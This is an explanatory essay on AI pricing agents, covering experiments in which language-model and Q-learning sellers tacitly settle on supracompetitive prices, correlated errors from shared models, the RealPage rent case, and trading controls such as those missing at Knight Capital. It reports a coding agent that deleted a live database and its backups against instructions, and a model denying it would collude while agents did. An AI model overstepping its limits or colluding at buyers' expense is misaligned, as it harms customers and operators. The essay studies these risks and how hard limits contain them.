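All three simulations concern financial assets, so they don't show how language models would price books. But they suggest that an agent's effect on a loop depends on what it sees and what its principal rewards. A shop's agent that sees only competitors' prices can't tell whether a rise reflects higher demand or another program's reaction to the agent's own last price.

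An anchor from outside the loop can keep prices from running away. Suppose bordeebook had estimated from other sales that the book was worth $50, and had charged the average of that figure and 1.27059 times profnath's price. The gain would have fallen from 1.268 to 0.634, and both prices would have settled at about $68. Even a poor estimate would have stopped the runaway, because the gain depends on the weight the seller gives its rival's price. With an estimate of $100, the prices would have settled at about $137.

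## Independent agents that settle on high prices

The booksellers' runaway ended because the price was absurd. Two pricing programs can also settle on a stable price that is only moderately too high. Each seller then earns more than it would under competition, at buyers' expense, so neither has a reason to report a fault. A buyer who sees two similar prices can't tell that both should be lower.

Economists call a price supracompetitive when it is above the level that independent competition would produce. Sellers can reach such a price by agreement, as some models did in Vending-Bench. But programs can also reach one when they can't exchange messages and nobody has told them to cooperate.

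### Measuring the overcharge

Many laboratory studies use the simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1 each. In every round, both set a price at the same time, and each of 100 customers buys one product or neither. If each seller chooses its most profitable price given the other's price, each charges about $1.47 and earns $22.29 a round. A single owner of both products would charge $1.92 and earn $33.75 a round on each. Prices would be 31% higher, and 21 more of the 100 customers would buy nothing.

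The profit-gain index places any result between those two benchmarks:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A seller that earns $28 a round has a profit gain of (28 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or about 50%. Some studies use prices in the formula instead of profits. The two versions can differ widely because a price above $1.92 hurts buyers further but reduces the sellers' profit.

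### How programs learn to punish a price cut

If two sellers both charge $1.92, either can earn about $41 that round instead of $33.75 by cutting its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92. Yet when Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs compete, the programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level. After a price cut, prices stayed low for a limited time and then gradually returned to a high level.

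Memory makes this possible. The market situation that each program scores is the pair of prices from the previous round, so it can learn one response to a rival that held its price and another to a rival that cut. The learning then runs roughly as follows:

1. At first both programs mostly try prices at random, and so collect scores for high and low prices in many situations.
2. One program cuts its price and gains for a round. The other earns more by cutting too than by staying high, so it learns to answer a cut with a cut.
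3. The score for the first cut includes later profit, so it falls as the programs learn what follows.
4. Once both prices are low, each program finds that raising its price pays if the other also raises its own, and prices climb back.
5. Random trials become rarer, and the pattern sets.

The punishment doesn't have to be long to deter a price cut. Suppose a program values a dollar of profit in each round at 95% of a dollar in the round before. Holding $1.92 forever is worth $675. A single cut to $1.66 is worth $682 if the rival doesn't respond, but only $672 if it sets off one round at $1.47 before prices recover. The program's scores now reflect the threat of that response, even though nobody programmed it.

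### Long training and sensitive settings

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows Calvano and colleagues in treating a Q-learning program as trained once its preferred price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Those final rounds alone would take 274 years if the program set one price a day, and almost three years if it set one every 15 minutes. A firm could train the program in a simulation first, but real rivals and customers may behave differently from the simulated ones.

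The result also depends on the algorithm. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning programs, not including Q-learning, in a harsher market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include a program called UCB. UCB favors options it has tried less often, and two copies of it kept prices close to the highest allowed. Either copy could have nearly doubled its profit by undercutting the other, so prices were high because the programs had failed to learn, not because undercutting would have been punished.

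Asker, Fershtman and Pakes raised a similar doubt about Q-learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the difference is in how the programs explore, and that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. The distinction matters in practice because a better learner would have undercut its rival in the UCB market, but has no reason to undercut a rival that punishes price cuts.

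### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. As Keppo and colleagues summarize it, pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because if it had only forecast demand better, a station that adopted it alone should also have gained.

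However, the stations chose whether to adopt the programs, and competitors that modernize together may share other advantages. Higher margins also don't show whether the programs punished price cuts or reached high prices in some other way.

### Two language models and the wording of a prompt

Language models avoid the training problem because they can set a plausible price from the first round. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit, but didn't mention cooperation, retaliation or who the competitor was. The agents saw recent prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula.

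The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. In one, they repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The first brought total profits close to the monopoly level, while the second led to an average price of $1.69 and a profit gain of about 55%. When the researchers asked agents with the first prompt, the agents also answered that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt didn't add new information.

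When an agent with the undercutting prompt competed against one with the profitability prompt, the undercutting agent earned more. A seller whose rival uses the profitability prompt therefore has a reason to choose the undercutting prompt, although both sellers would earn more if both used the profitability prompt.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by about four cents on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The agents' written concerns about price wars therefore affected the prices they set.

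The price wars were mild. Under the profitability prompt, when one agent cut its price by ten cents, the other cut its price by about one cent on average in the next round. At that rate, even a lasting cut from $1.92 to $1.66 would have lowered the other agent's price by only about five cents, far too little to make the cut unprofitable. Unless the agents responded more sharply to big cuts, which an average over mostly small movements may miss, the expectation of a price war did more to hold prices up than any actual retaliation.

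Telling the agents to prefer early profits to later ones should have made price cuts more tempting, but it barely changed the average price. In February 2026 the researchers tested the profitability prompt again, this time with GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79, but the profit gain was only 43%. Two sellers that both charged $1.79 in every round would have gained about 89%, so the agents' prices must have varied considerably between rivals, rounds or runs. Although coordination was far from perfect, buyers still paid about a fifth more than under competition.

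### More sellers and mismatched agents

Keppo and colleagues tested whether prices stay high when there are more agents or the agents are less alike. They used an openly available DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and ran each arrangement ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. A run ended early if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

That test detects agreement at any price. Two agents told to care only about the current round passed it after 159 rounds on average, at the competitive price of $1.47. The study also compares every market with that two-seller price, even though competition among more sellers would push prices lower. The table therefore recalculates both benchmarks for each number of sellers, using the study's demand formula.

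| Sellers | Rounds until the test was met | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 26% |

Buyers fared worse with three agents than with two, because the three settled on the full monopoly price. With five agents, prices never converged and the market did not meet the study's test for collusion, but even the lowest price in the final round was on average 15% above the competitive level.

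Differences between two agents also mattered. Prices were 22% above the competitive level when two patient agents met, but 10% when one of them cared only about the current round and 7% when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. The effect of hidden prices follows from the logic of punishment, because a rival that doesn't notice a cut won't respond to it. If a detected cut ends the high price for good, a seller resists the temptation only if

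value of next round's profit ≥ gain from cutting / (gain from cutting + chance of detection × loss per round)

In the two-seller market, a seller gains about $7.40 in the round when it cuts its price, but loses $11.46 in each later round if the rival notices. If the rival always notices, keeping the price high is more profitable as long as the seller values next round's profit at more than 39% of this round's. If the rival notices only one cut in ten, the seller has to value next round's profit at more than 87% of this round's.

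An agent paired with a Q-learning program kept prices only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. But pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version barely changed the price. The larger model set a steady price early, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

The title's claim of fragility looks weaker with a more capable model. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged $2.31 on average. The average fell to $2.00 when the agents differed in patience and to $2.09 when they had unequal data, both still above the monopoly price. The study counts these lower prices as weaker collusion, but sellers charging them would have earned more. If both sellers charged the average price, the two patient agents would have a profit gain of only about 14%, because nearly two-thirds of customers would buy nothing. The mismatched pairs would have a profit gain of 83% to 96%.

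### One model, different set-ups

Bichler and colleagues measured how much an agent's set-up affects prices by giving Gemini 3 Flash two jobs in the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In one, it read the raw history of both sellers' prices and set a price every round. In the other, it read a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, wrote a list of probabilities that a program used to draw prices. Customers kept 15% of the total benefit from trade when two copies with raw histories competed, and 95% when two copies with summaries did.

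The researchers then changed one feature at a time in the market of Calvano and colleagues. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when agents were asked for probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history roughly halved the overcharge, and with the complete summary set-up, prices were 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. So what the agent reads seems to matter more than how it states its price.

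Agents with different set-ups can still keep prices high in the same market. In one run, an agent with raw histories held the highest allowed price, while an agent with summaries undercut it slightly in a third of the last 100 rounds and collected 66% of the profit. In another, four agents with raw histories all charged the maximum from round 74 onward, unlike the four sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study. These are single runs, so they don't show how common either outcome is.

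### What the simulated markets leave out

High prices attract new sellers, but the number of sellers in these markets is normally fixed. If two sellers charged $1.92, a newcomer with a similar product could charge $1.59 and earn about $34 a round, slightly more than each of the two earned before the newcomer arrived. Coordination would then last only if entry were expensive or the newcomer also coordinated.

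The simulated sellers also sell only one product each. A shop with 40,000 products can't easily tell whether a rival's lower price on one of them is an attack, a clearance sale or an error, which should make it harder to learn to punish price cuts. But sellers with many products can divide the market among themselves. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms that each traded several goods came to specialize without communicating directly.

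In the language-model experiments, the sellers typically have identical costs, which makes a common price easy to find. Calvano and colleagues' programs kept prices high even when costs were unequal, and Fish and colleagues' agents did so when one product was better than the other. Nobody knows whether language models would keep prices high if sellers' costs differed, changed over time and were hidden from rivals.

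Buyers' agents could help by comparing every offer, but that may not be enough to keep prices down. In Bichler and colleagues' market, every customer bought from the cheapest seller, yet sellers' agents with raw histories still kept prices high. Shopping agents also have biases that sellers can exploit, such as a tendency to take the first offer. *Institutional AI* cites research in which platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit such biases.

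### Remedies

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compares three remedies in the two-seller market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and seven runs for each condition. With the profitability prompt and no remedy, prices were 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Warning the sellers in the prompt that the market was monitored reduced this to 24%. A penalty that grew with each seller's accumulated overcharge reduced it to 8%. Adding a third seller that priced at random around $1.47 pushed prices below the competitive level for that market.

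Instructions are easy to give, but their effects are hard to predict. With the monitoring warning, prices in six of seven runs were still above the competitive level. But Keppo and colleagues found that telling two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion lowered prices to $1.04, four cents above cost. At that price a seller earns about $2 a round instead of $22, so few firms would adopt this instruction voluntarily, and an authority would struggle to check that they had kept it.

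The penalty worked even though the agents received only their profits after the deduction. But the simulated regulator was given the exact competitive price, while a real one would have to estimate it from costs and demand. If a regulator estimated $1.60 instead of the correct $1.47, sellers could keep a profit gain of about 43% without paying a penalty.

The random entrant is somewhat unrealistic because it never reacted to the other sellers, so they couldn't get it to charge a high price. A real entrant might use a language model too, and the three agents in Keppo and colleagues' study ended up charging the monopoly price.

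Two sets of experiments support restricting the data agents can see, but online sellers can read each other's posted prices, so a rule would mostly affect private data like that in the RealPage case. Even an agent that can't see its rival's price can infer from its own sales that a high price still works. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, such an agent followed its rival upward and earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. Encouraging sellers to use different algorithms also has limits, since two sizes of the same model coordinated almost as well as two identical copies.

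Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the complete pricing system, including its prompt, memory and data, against several kinds of competitor. Before its agent sets any real prices, a firm could run these tests in a simulated market with a known competitive price and measure the profit gain. Asking the agent whether it would collude is easier but tells the firm little. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and the answer was no, even though GPT-4 agents had already priced close to the monopoly level in their experiment.

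## Correlated errors when many firms use one model or vendor

Firms across a market can also set wrong prices at the same time without coordinating. This can happen through a correlated error, which is a mistake that several decision-makers make because they share a model, data or vendor. Suppose 100 landlords use the same software, and its vendor counts some empty apartments twice. The software overstates supply, so all 100 landlords charge too little and lose money, even though none of them reacted to the others.

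Unlike coordination, a correlated error can push prices either way, and a firm that noticed it would want to correct it. But the error is hard to notice when competitors share it. A landlord who alone charges $200 too much is left with an empty apartment. If every building nearby is also $200 too expensive, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go, and the landlord's rent looks normal compared with the rents next door.

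### Why the errors stop cancelling out

Suppose n firms estimate the same value. Each firm's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two firms have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n²:

variance of the average error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

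Adding firms shrinks only the second term. The table shows the standard deviation of the market-wide error when σ is $20,000, as in the iBuyer example.

| Firms | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $8,900 | $10,600 | $16,500 |
| 20 | $4,500 | $7,600 | $15,700 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $6,600 | $15,500 |

With 100 firms, the market-wide error is 0.1σ if the firms err independently and about 0.78σ if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.6. The correlated error is larger than it would be with only two independent firms.

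Correlated errors make the winner's curse milder, because the curse depends on how much the bidders' estimates differ. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, the highest of ten estimates is about $19,500 too high on average, compared with $30,800 when errors are independent. But if the shared part of the error is a market forecast that is too high, it affects every house, and the buyers all overpay in the same months.

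### A better model that leaves both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a model can do harm even in ordinary market conditions. In the paper's setting, two firms each hire one candidate. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

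The same problem can affect two house buyers. Suppose three houses are for sale. One would bring a profit of $12,000 and the other two nothing. Each buyer's own appraisal identifies the good house half the time and otherwise ranks the three at random. A shared model identifies it 65% of the time and otherwise ranks them at random. One buyer's expected profit is then:

| | Other buyer uses its own appraisal | Other buyer uses the shared model |
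|---|---|---|
| Own appraisal | $5,500 | $5,050 |
| Shared model | $6,250 | $5,300 |

Each buyer earns more by using the shared model, whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each ends up $200 worse off than if neither had. If the first buyer misses the good house, a second buyer with the same ranking has a 50% chance of finding it, compared with 75% if it used its own appraisal.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem assumes that a more accurate ranking gives a better first choice and eventually approaches the true order. It also needs two conditions:

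1. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is worth more on average than the next one on that list. This is why a fresh ranking helps the firm that chooses second.
2. The firm that chooses second does better if its rival's ranking is less accurate.

However accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is then some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though they would hire better people without it. The theorem doesn't cover every more accurate algorithm. In the house example, the harm occurs only if the shared model is right between 60% and 75% of the time. Below that range, a buyer whose rival used the shared model would keep its own appraisal. Above it, both buyers gain from sharing, so a better model can remove this harm.

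The harm may also be small. The two buyers lose less than 4% of their combined profit. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a different hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare, but it does not settle whether this holds in other models. Both results concern firms competing for scarce candidates, so they apply more directly to agents that choose houses or suppliers than to shops that post prices.

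### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Firms could avoid sharing a model by buying from different AI companies, but that helps only if the companies' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two public sets of multiple-choice results. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set (71 models) and 42% in the other (349 models), compared with the 33% and 13% expected from random guessing.

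Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only two to seven percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy and other features. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, but they aren't necessarily worse for a market. With many firms, the variance of the market-wide error is about ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between firms' errors and σ is the standard deviation of each firm's error. If ρ doubled, the market-wide error would still fall as long as σ fell by more than about 29%.

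The 60% is a rate of agreement, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula. A third test comes closer to measuring ρ. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues subtracted human ratings to find each model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. This may be too high, because any mistake in the human rating appears in both models' errors. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', two models with unrelated errors would still show a correlation of 0.5.

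The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so error doesn't explain the whole difference. A supplier could be shut out in the same way if most of its customers' purchasing agents ranked it low.

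None of these tests involved prices. Pricing agents also see different data and instructions, which should make their errors less alike. But in simulations by Ross and colleagues, shared false commentary misled whole markets of language-model traders. A direct test would be to have several models value the same houses before they sell, then use the sale prices to calculate each model's errors and see how closely they correlate across models.

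### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models suffered unprecedented losses. Such a fund buys shares its model favors and sells short those it expects to do badly; that is, it sells borrowed shares and buys them back later. When the whole market moves, gains on one set of shares largely offset losses on the other, so the fund can borrow heavily.

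Suppose a fund with $100 million of its own money buys $500 million of shares and sells another $500 million short. If the shares it owns fall by 2% and the shares it sold short rise by 2%, it loses $20 million, a fifth of its capital. To return to holding five times its capital on each side, it has to sell $90 million of the shares it owns and buy back $110 million of the shares it sold short. Those trades push prices further against every fund with similar holdings.

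Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that the losses probably began when a large fund or a bank's trading desk was forced to sell a portfolio quickly, perhaps because its lenders demanded more cash. They thought this sale put pressure on other funds. In the 2011 version of the paper, they identified a brief burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell also withdrew some of their capital.

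This explanation is inferred from hedge-fund returns, market transactions and simulated portfolios, not from records of what each fund held. If it is right, the funds didn't need to share a vendor, because they had built similar portfolios independently. Their models may even have been right about which shares were cheap, but the funds all underestimated how many others might have to sell the same shares. A backtest of one fund's strategy could easily miss that risk, because its past prices came from a time when fewer funds may have held those shares.

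Once the selling began, the funds affected each other through prices, as traders did in the Flash Crash. But the danger had built up earlier, as each fund added to similar holdings. AI agents that run on a few models could create the same danger if they recommend similar shares to many customers.

### RealPage's rent recommendations

Several states joined the Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, the largest American supplier of software for setting apartment rents. In January 2025 they added six property managers as defendants. The amended complaint, printed by the Federal Register (2025), alleges that two of its programs, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents:

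1. RealPage retrained AI Revenue Management three or four times a year on millions of signed leases, applications and records of visits. It used the resulting estimates for every client in the country.
2. Each night, the programs compared a building with similar ones nearby and calculated a market minimum and maximum from the rents in their signed leases.
3. They used competitors' leases to estimate how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent.
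4. If competitors' rents rose, they recommended an increase even when the building's own supply and demand were in balance.

Demand estimates for a building with too little history used data from a similar "surrogate" building. One of the largest landlords used surrogates at more than 80% of its properties. Two competitors with the same surrogates would get similar estimates, including the same errors.

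The programs never recommended a rent below the market minimum but could recommend one above the maximum. Suppose the best rent for an apartment is $2,000, and the software's estimate is equally likely to be $150 too low or $150 too high. If market rents range from $1,900 to $2,100, the software raises the low estimate from $1,850 to $1,900 but leaves the high one at $2,150. Its recommendations therefore average $2,025, even though its estimates average $2,000. If every landlord in the comparison followed the software, the minimum would also be unlikely to fall.

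Landlords could reject RealPage's recommendations, but rejecting them took more work than accepting them. A property manager could accept many at once, but had to reject them individually and give a business reason for each. RealPage's advisors reviewed the reasons and took disagreements to the manager's superior. An automatic setting accepted changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week by default, so a $2,000 rent could rise by $160 in a week without anyone approving it. Advisors encouraged reluctant landlords to turn the setting on with a limit of 0%, so that the advisors would later only have to persuade them to raise the limit.

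Landlords set rents within 1% of the recommendation 40% to 50% of the time, and within 5% more than 85% of the time. The second figure is weak evidence that the software influenced them, because rents rarely change much from one day to the next, and a manager who ignored the software might often have set a rent within 5% anyway. However, the programs also used competitors' data to turn the rent for a type of apartment into prices for individual units, so this data affected even landlords who rejected every recommendation.

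The RealPage case involves both correlated error and something closer to coordination. Landlords shared the software's mistakes, but the complaint also alleges that they knew the programs would align their rents and that they benefited from the alignment.

### What the settlement changed

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina's own case continues. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the main terms:

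| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No private data from competing landlords, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from current leases |
| Location | No training on areas smaller than a state, or smaller than the country for new models |
| Surrogate buildings | Private data from another owner's building only if it is in a different metropolitan area and the landlord lacks two years of suitable data |
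| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord sets its own limits |
| Market minimum and maximum | Recommendations can go below one by the same percentage as above the other |
| Refusals | RealPage can't obstruct them or reward acceptance |

A monitor will check compliance for three years. The settlement lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. The equal limits would remove the bias in the rent example. If the landlord allowed 3% on either side of the range, the software could recommend both $1,850 and $2,150, which average $2,000.

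The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for competition, objected that landlords could still follow common pricing rules under the settlement. If RealPage recommended a 20% increase to everyone, each landlord could safely adopt a 10% increase, knowing that competitors had probably received the same advice. The institute also asked the government to clarify wording that might let RealPage keep using data from all its clients. Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the government told the court the settlement fully resolved its concerns.

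The settlement does more to reduce shared data than shared errors. RealPage's clients still use the same underlying models. The rule on data age could make those models slower to reflect a structural change in the market, and the delay would affect every client at once. Current data from each landlord's own building should limit that delay.

A proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, comes closer to addressing the choice of vendor. It would bar Willow Bridge from agreeing with a competitor to use a particular pricing product, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). But two landlords that independently chose the same product would still share its errors.

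### What firms gain by sharing, and how to limit the damage

A shared model can be cheaper and more accurate because its vendor spreads the cost over many clients and learns from more data. Suppose 100 firms use their own models, each with a typical error of $20,000 that is independent of the others, and then all switch to a shared model with a typical error of $10,000. Each firm's typical error halves, but the typical error in the average across firms rises from $2,000 to $10,000 because the firms' errors no longer offset each other.

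Whether that is a good exchange depends on what happens when many firms are wrong at once. If 100 shops misprice socks on the same day, one shop's loss doesn't make another's worse, so the more accurate model is better. The exchange is worse for house buyers with large debts, who might all have to sell in the same falling market, and for tenants who can't find a building with a different price.

A firm that wants a second model to diversify its errors should compare candidates' errors on its own past sales, since the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that choosing a different brand does not guarantee different errors. Averaging two equally accurate models cuts the error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 11% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Firms have too little reason to pay for diversity because part of the benefit goes to everyone else in the market.

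A vendor can correct a fault for all its clients with one update, but a faulty update also reaches them all. Staggered updates limit this risk. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 clients, and a bad update costs each of them $1,000 a day for the three days it takes to notice. Releasing it to everyone at once costs $3 million, while trying it on 50 clients first costs $150,000. But if a good update saves each client $100 a day, making the other 950 wait three days costs $285,000. The trial is therefore worthwhile if more than about one update in 11 is faulty. Staggering updates does not address errors already in the model.

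Concentration reporting would show authorities how many firms depend on the same supplier. If clients of the same vendor share all its errors, and different vendors' errors are unrelated, the variance of the market-wide error is σ² times the sum of the vendors' squared market shares. Competition authorities already use that sum to measure concentration. With five vendors of equal market share, the market-wide error has a standard deviation of 0.45σ. If three of the five use the same language model and share its errors, this rises to 0.66σ, so a report that lists only vendors would understate the risk.

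In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take correlated positions and act alike in a crisis. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, discussed indicators for monitoring financial firms' use of AI and their dependence on a few suppliers. Such indicators can show a shared supplier, but they would miss funds that independently built the same portfolio, as in 2007. To detect those, an authority would also need to compare firms' holdings.

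## Hard limits, sanity checks and circuit breakers

A firm can cap in advance how much one pricing error can cost, even though it can't prevent every error and changing its model or vendor may only replace one set of errors with another. Stock exchanges and brokers have tried for decades to contain the cost of errors with limits on prices, order sizes and losses, and regulators' reports show which limits worked.

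### From input check to refund

Suppose a shop's software buys winter coats, usually 50 at a time for $40 each. The shop could use seven kinds of control, listed here roughly in the order they act.

| Control | What it does | Example for the coat buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Rejects missing, old or implausible data | No order if the price list shows a coat at $0 |
| Price floor or ceiling | Refuses a price outside a set range | At most $50 a coat |
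| Size or spending cap | Refuses an order, or a total over a period, above a set amount | At most $3,000 an order and $8,000 a week |
| Rate limit | Restricts the number of actions in a period | At most five orders a day |
| Loss limit | Stops the software once losses pass a set amount | $1,000 lost on coats this month |
| Halt | Stops all activity, including sound orders | No orders until a manager restarts the software |
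| Reversal | Undoes an action | Cancellation within 24 hours |

Checks on inputs and prices act before any money moves, but somebody has to know beforehand what a bad input or price looks like. A loss limit can stop an error that nobody foresaw, but only after the firm has lost some money. A circuit breaker automatically halts the system when a price, loss or rate of activity passes a threshold.

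Most of these controls can either warn a person about a problem and let them continue, or block the action whatever that person thinks.

A firm that uses a language model also has to choose between an instruction in the prompt, such as "never spend more than $3,000", and a hard limit in the payment system or other software that the agent can't change. A hard limit works even if the agent ignores its instructions. A second AI agent that approves the first one's decisions, as in Project Vend, is not a hard limit, because people can persuade it too.

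ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes a case where instructions failed. A coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was doing routine work in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. According to the company's founder, the agent tried to fix the problem with a single command that turned out to delete the live database and its backups. It later wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given". The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data. Customers who deleted something through Railway's website could already undo it for 48 hours, but commands from software took effect at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both, which protects customers whether or not an agent follows its instructions.

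### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the software that sent its orders to exchanges. Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault to 2003.

That year Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors and reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's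 eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

Knight had received warnings. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large position growing in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

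Technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. Its total loss was 6.9% of the $6.65 billion value of its unwanted positions. The table shows the estimated effect of blocking new orders at various caps, assuming that the positions grew steadily and always lost 6.9% of their value.

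| Cap on unwanted positions | Time until the block | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million | $459.9 million |
| $50 million | 20 seconds | $3.5 million | $456.5 million |
| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $35 million | $425 million |
| $2 billion | 13.5 minutes | $138 million | $322 million |

Even a cap 1,000 times the account's own limit would have prevented 70% of the loss, so the exact level mattered much less than whether the cap could stop orders.

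Smaller positions would probably have lost less than 6.9%, because Knight's own trading moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half the trades and the price moved by more than 10%. But exchanges can still complete orders that a firm sent before it reached its cap. Knight's position limits for its trading groups did not count these orders, and at this pace ten seconds' worth of orders would have added $25 million to the position.

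A cap on the size of each order would have been useless because Knight's average trade was for only about 100 shares. A loss limit might have reacted late, because heavy buying pushes up the price and makes the shares a firm already owns look more valuable. The SEC mentions a simpler control that Knight lacked, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That would have revealed the fault almost immediately.

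The SEC also notes that a second technician could have found the missed server. That check would have prevented this particular error, but Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk quoted prices based on leftover test data. It fixed only that system. A firm-wide cap would have limited both losses, even if nobody had foreseen the cause. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a loss limit. It paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, which already required brokers to block orders above a preset amount of capital.

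### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units. This created orders for 349 stocks worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

The trader checked the field that was supposed to show the total value. The price feed wasn't working, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. An input check should have treated the missing price as an error instead of replacing it with a number.

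The software then showed 711 messages in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 visible. The Bank of England reports that 65 of them were blocks and the rest were warnings. The trader overrode all the warnings without scrolling down. A final confirmation box gave the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| As typed | $444 billion |
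| Left after blocks on orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares | $196 billion |
| Left after missing data and closed markets stopped seven more | $189 billion |
| Left after automatic suspensions during trading | $25 billion |
| Actually sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

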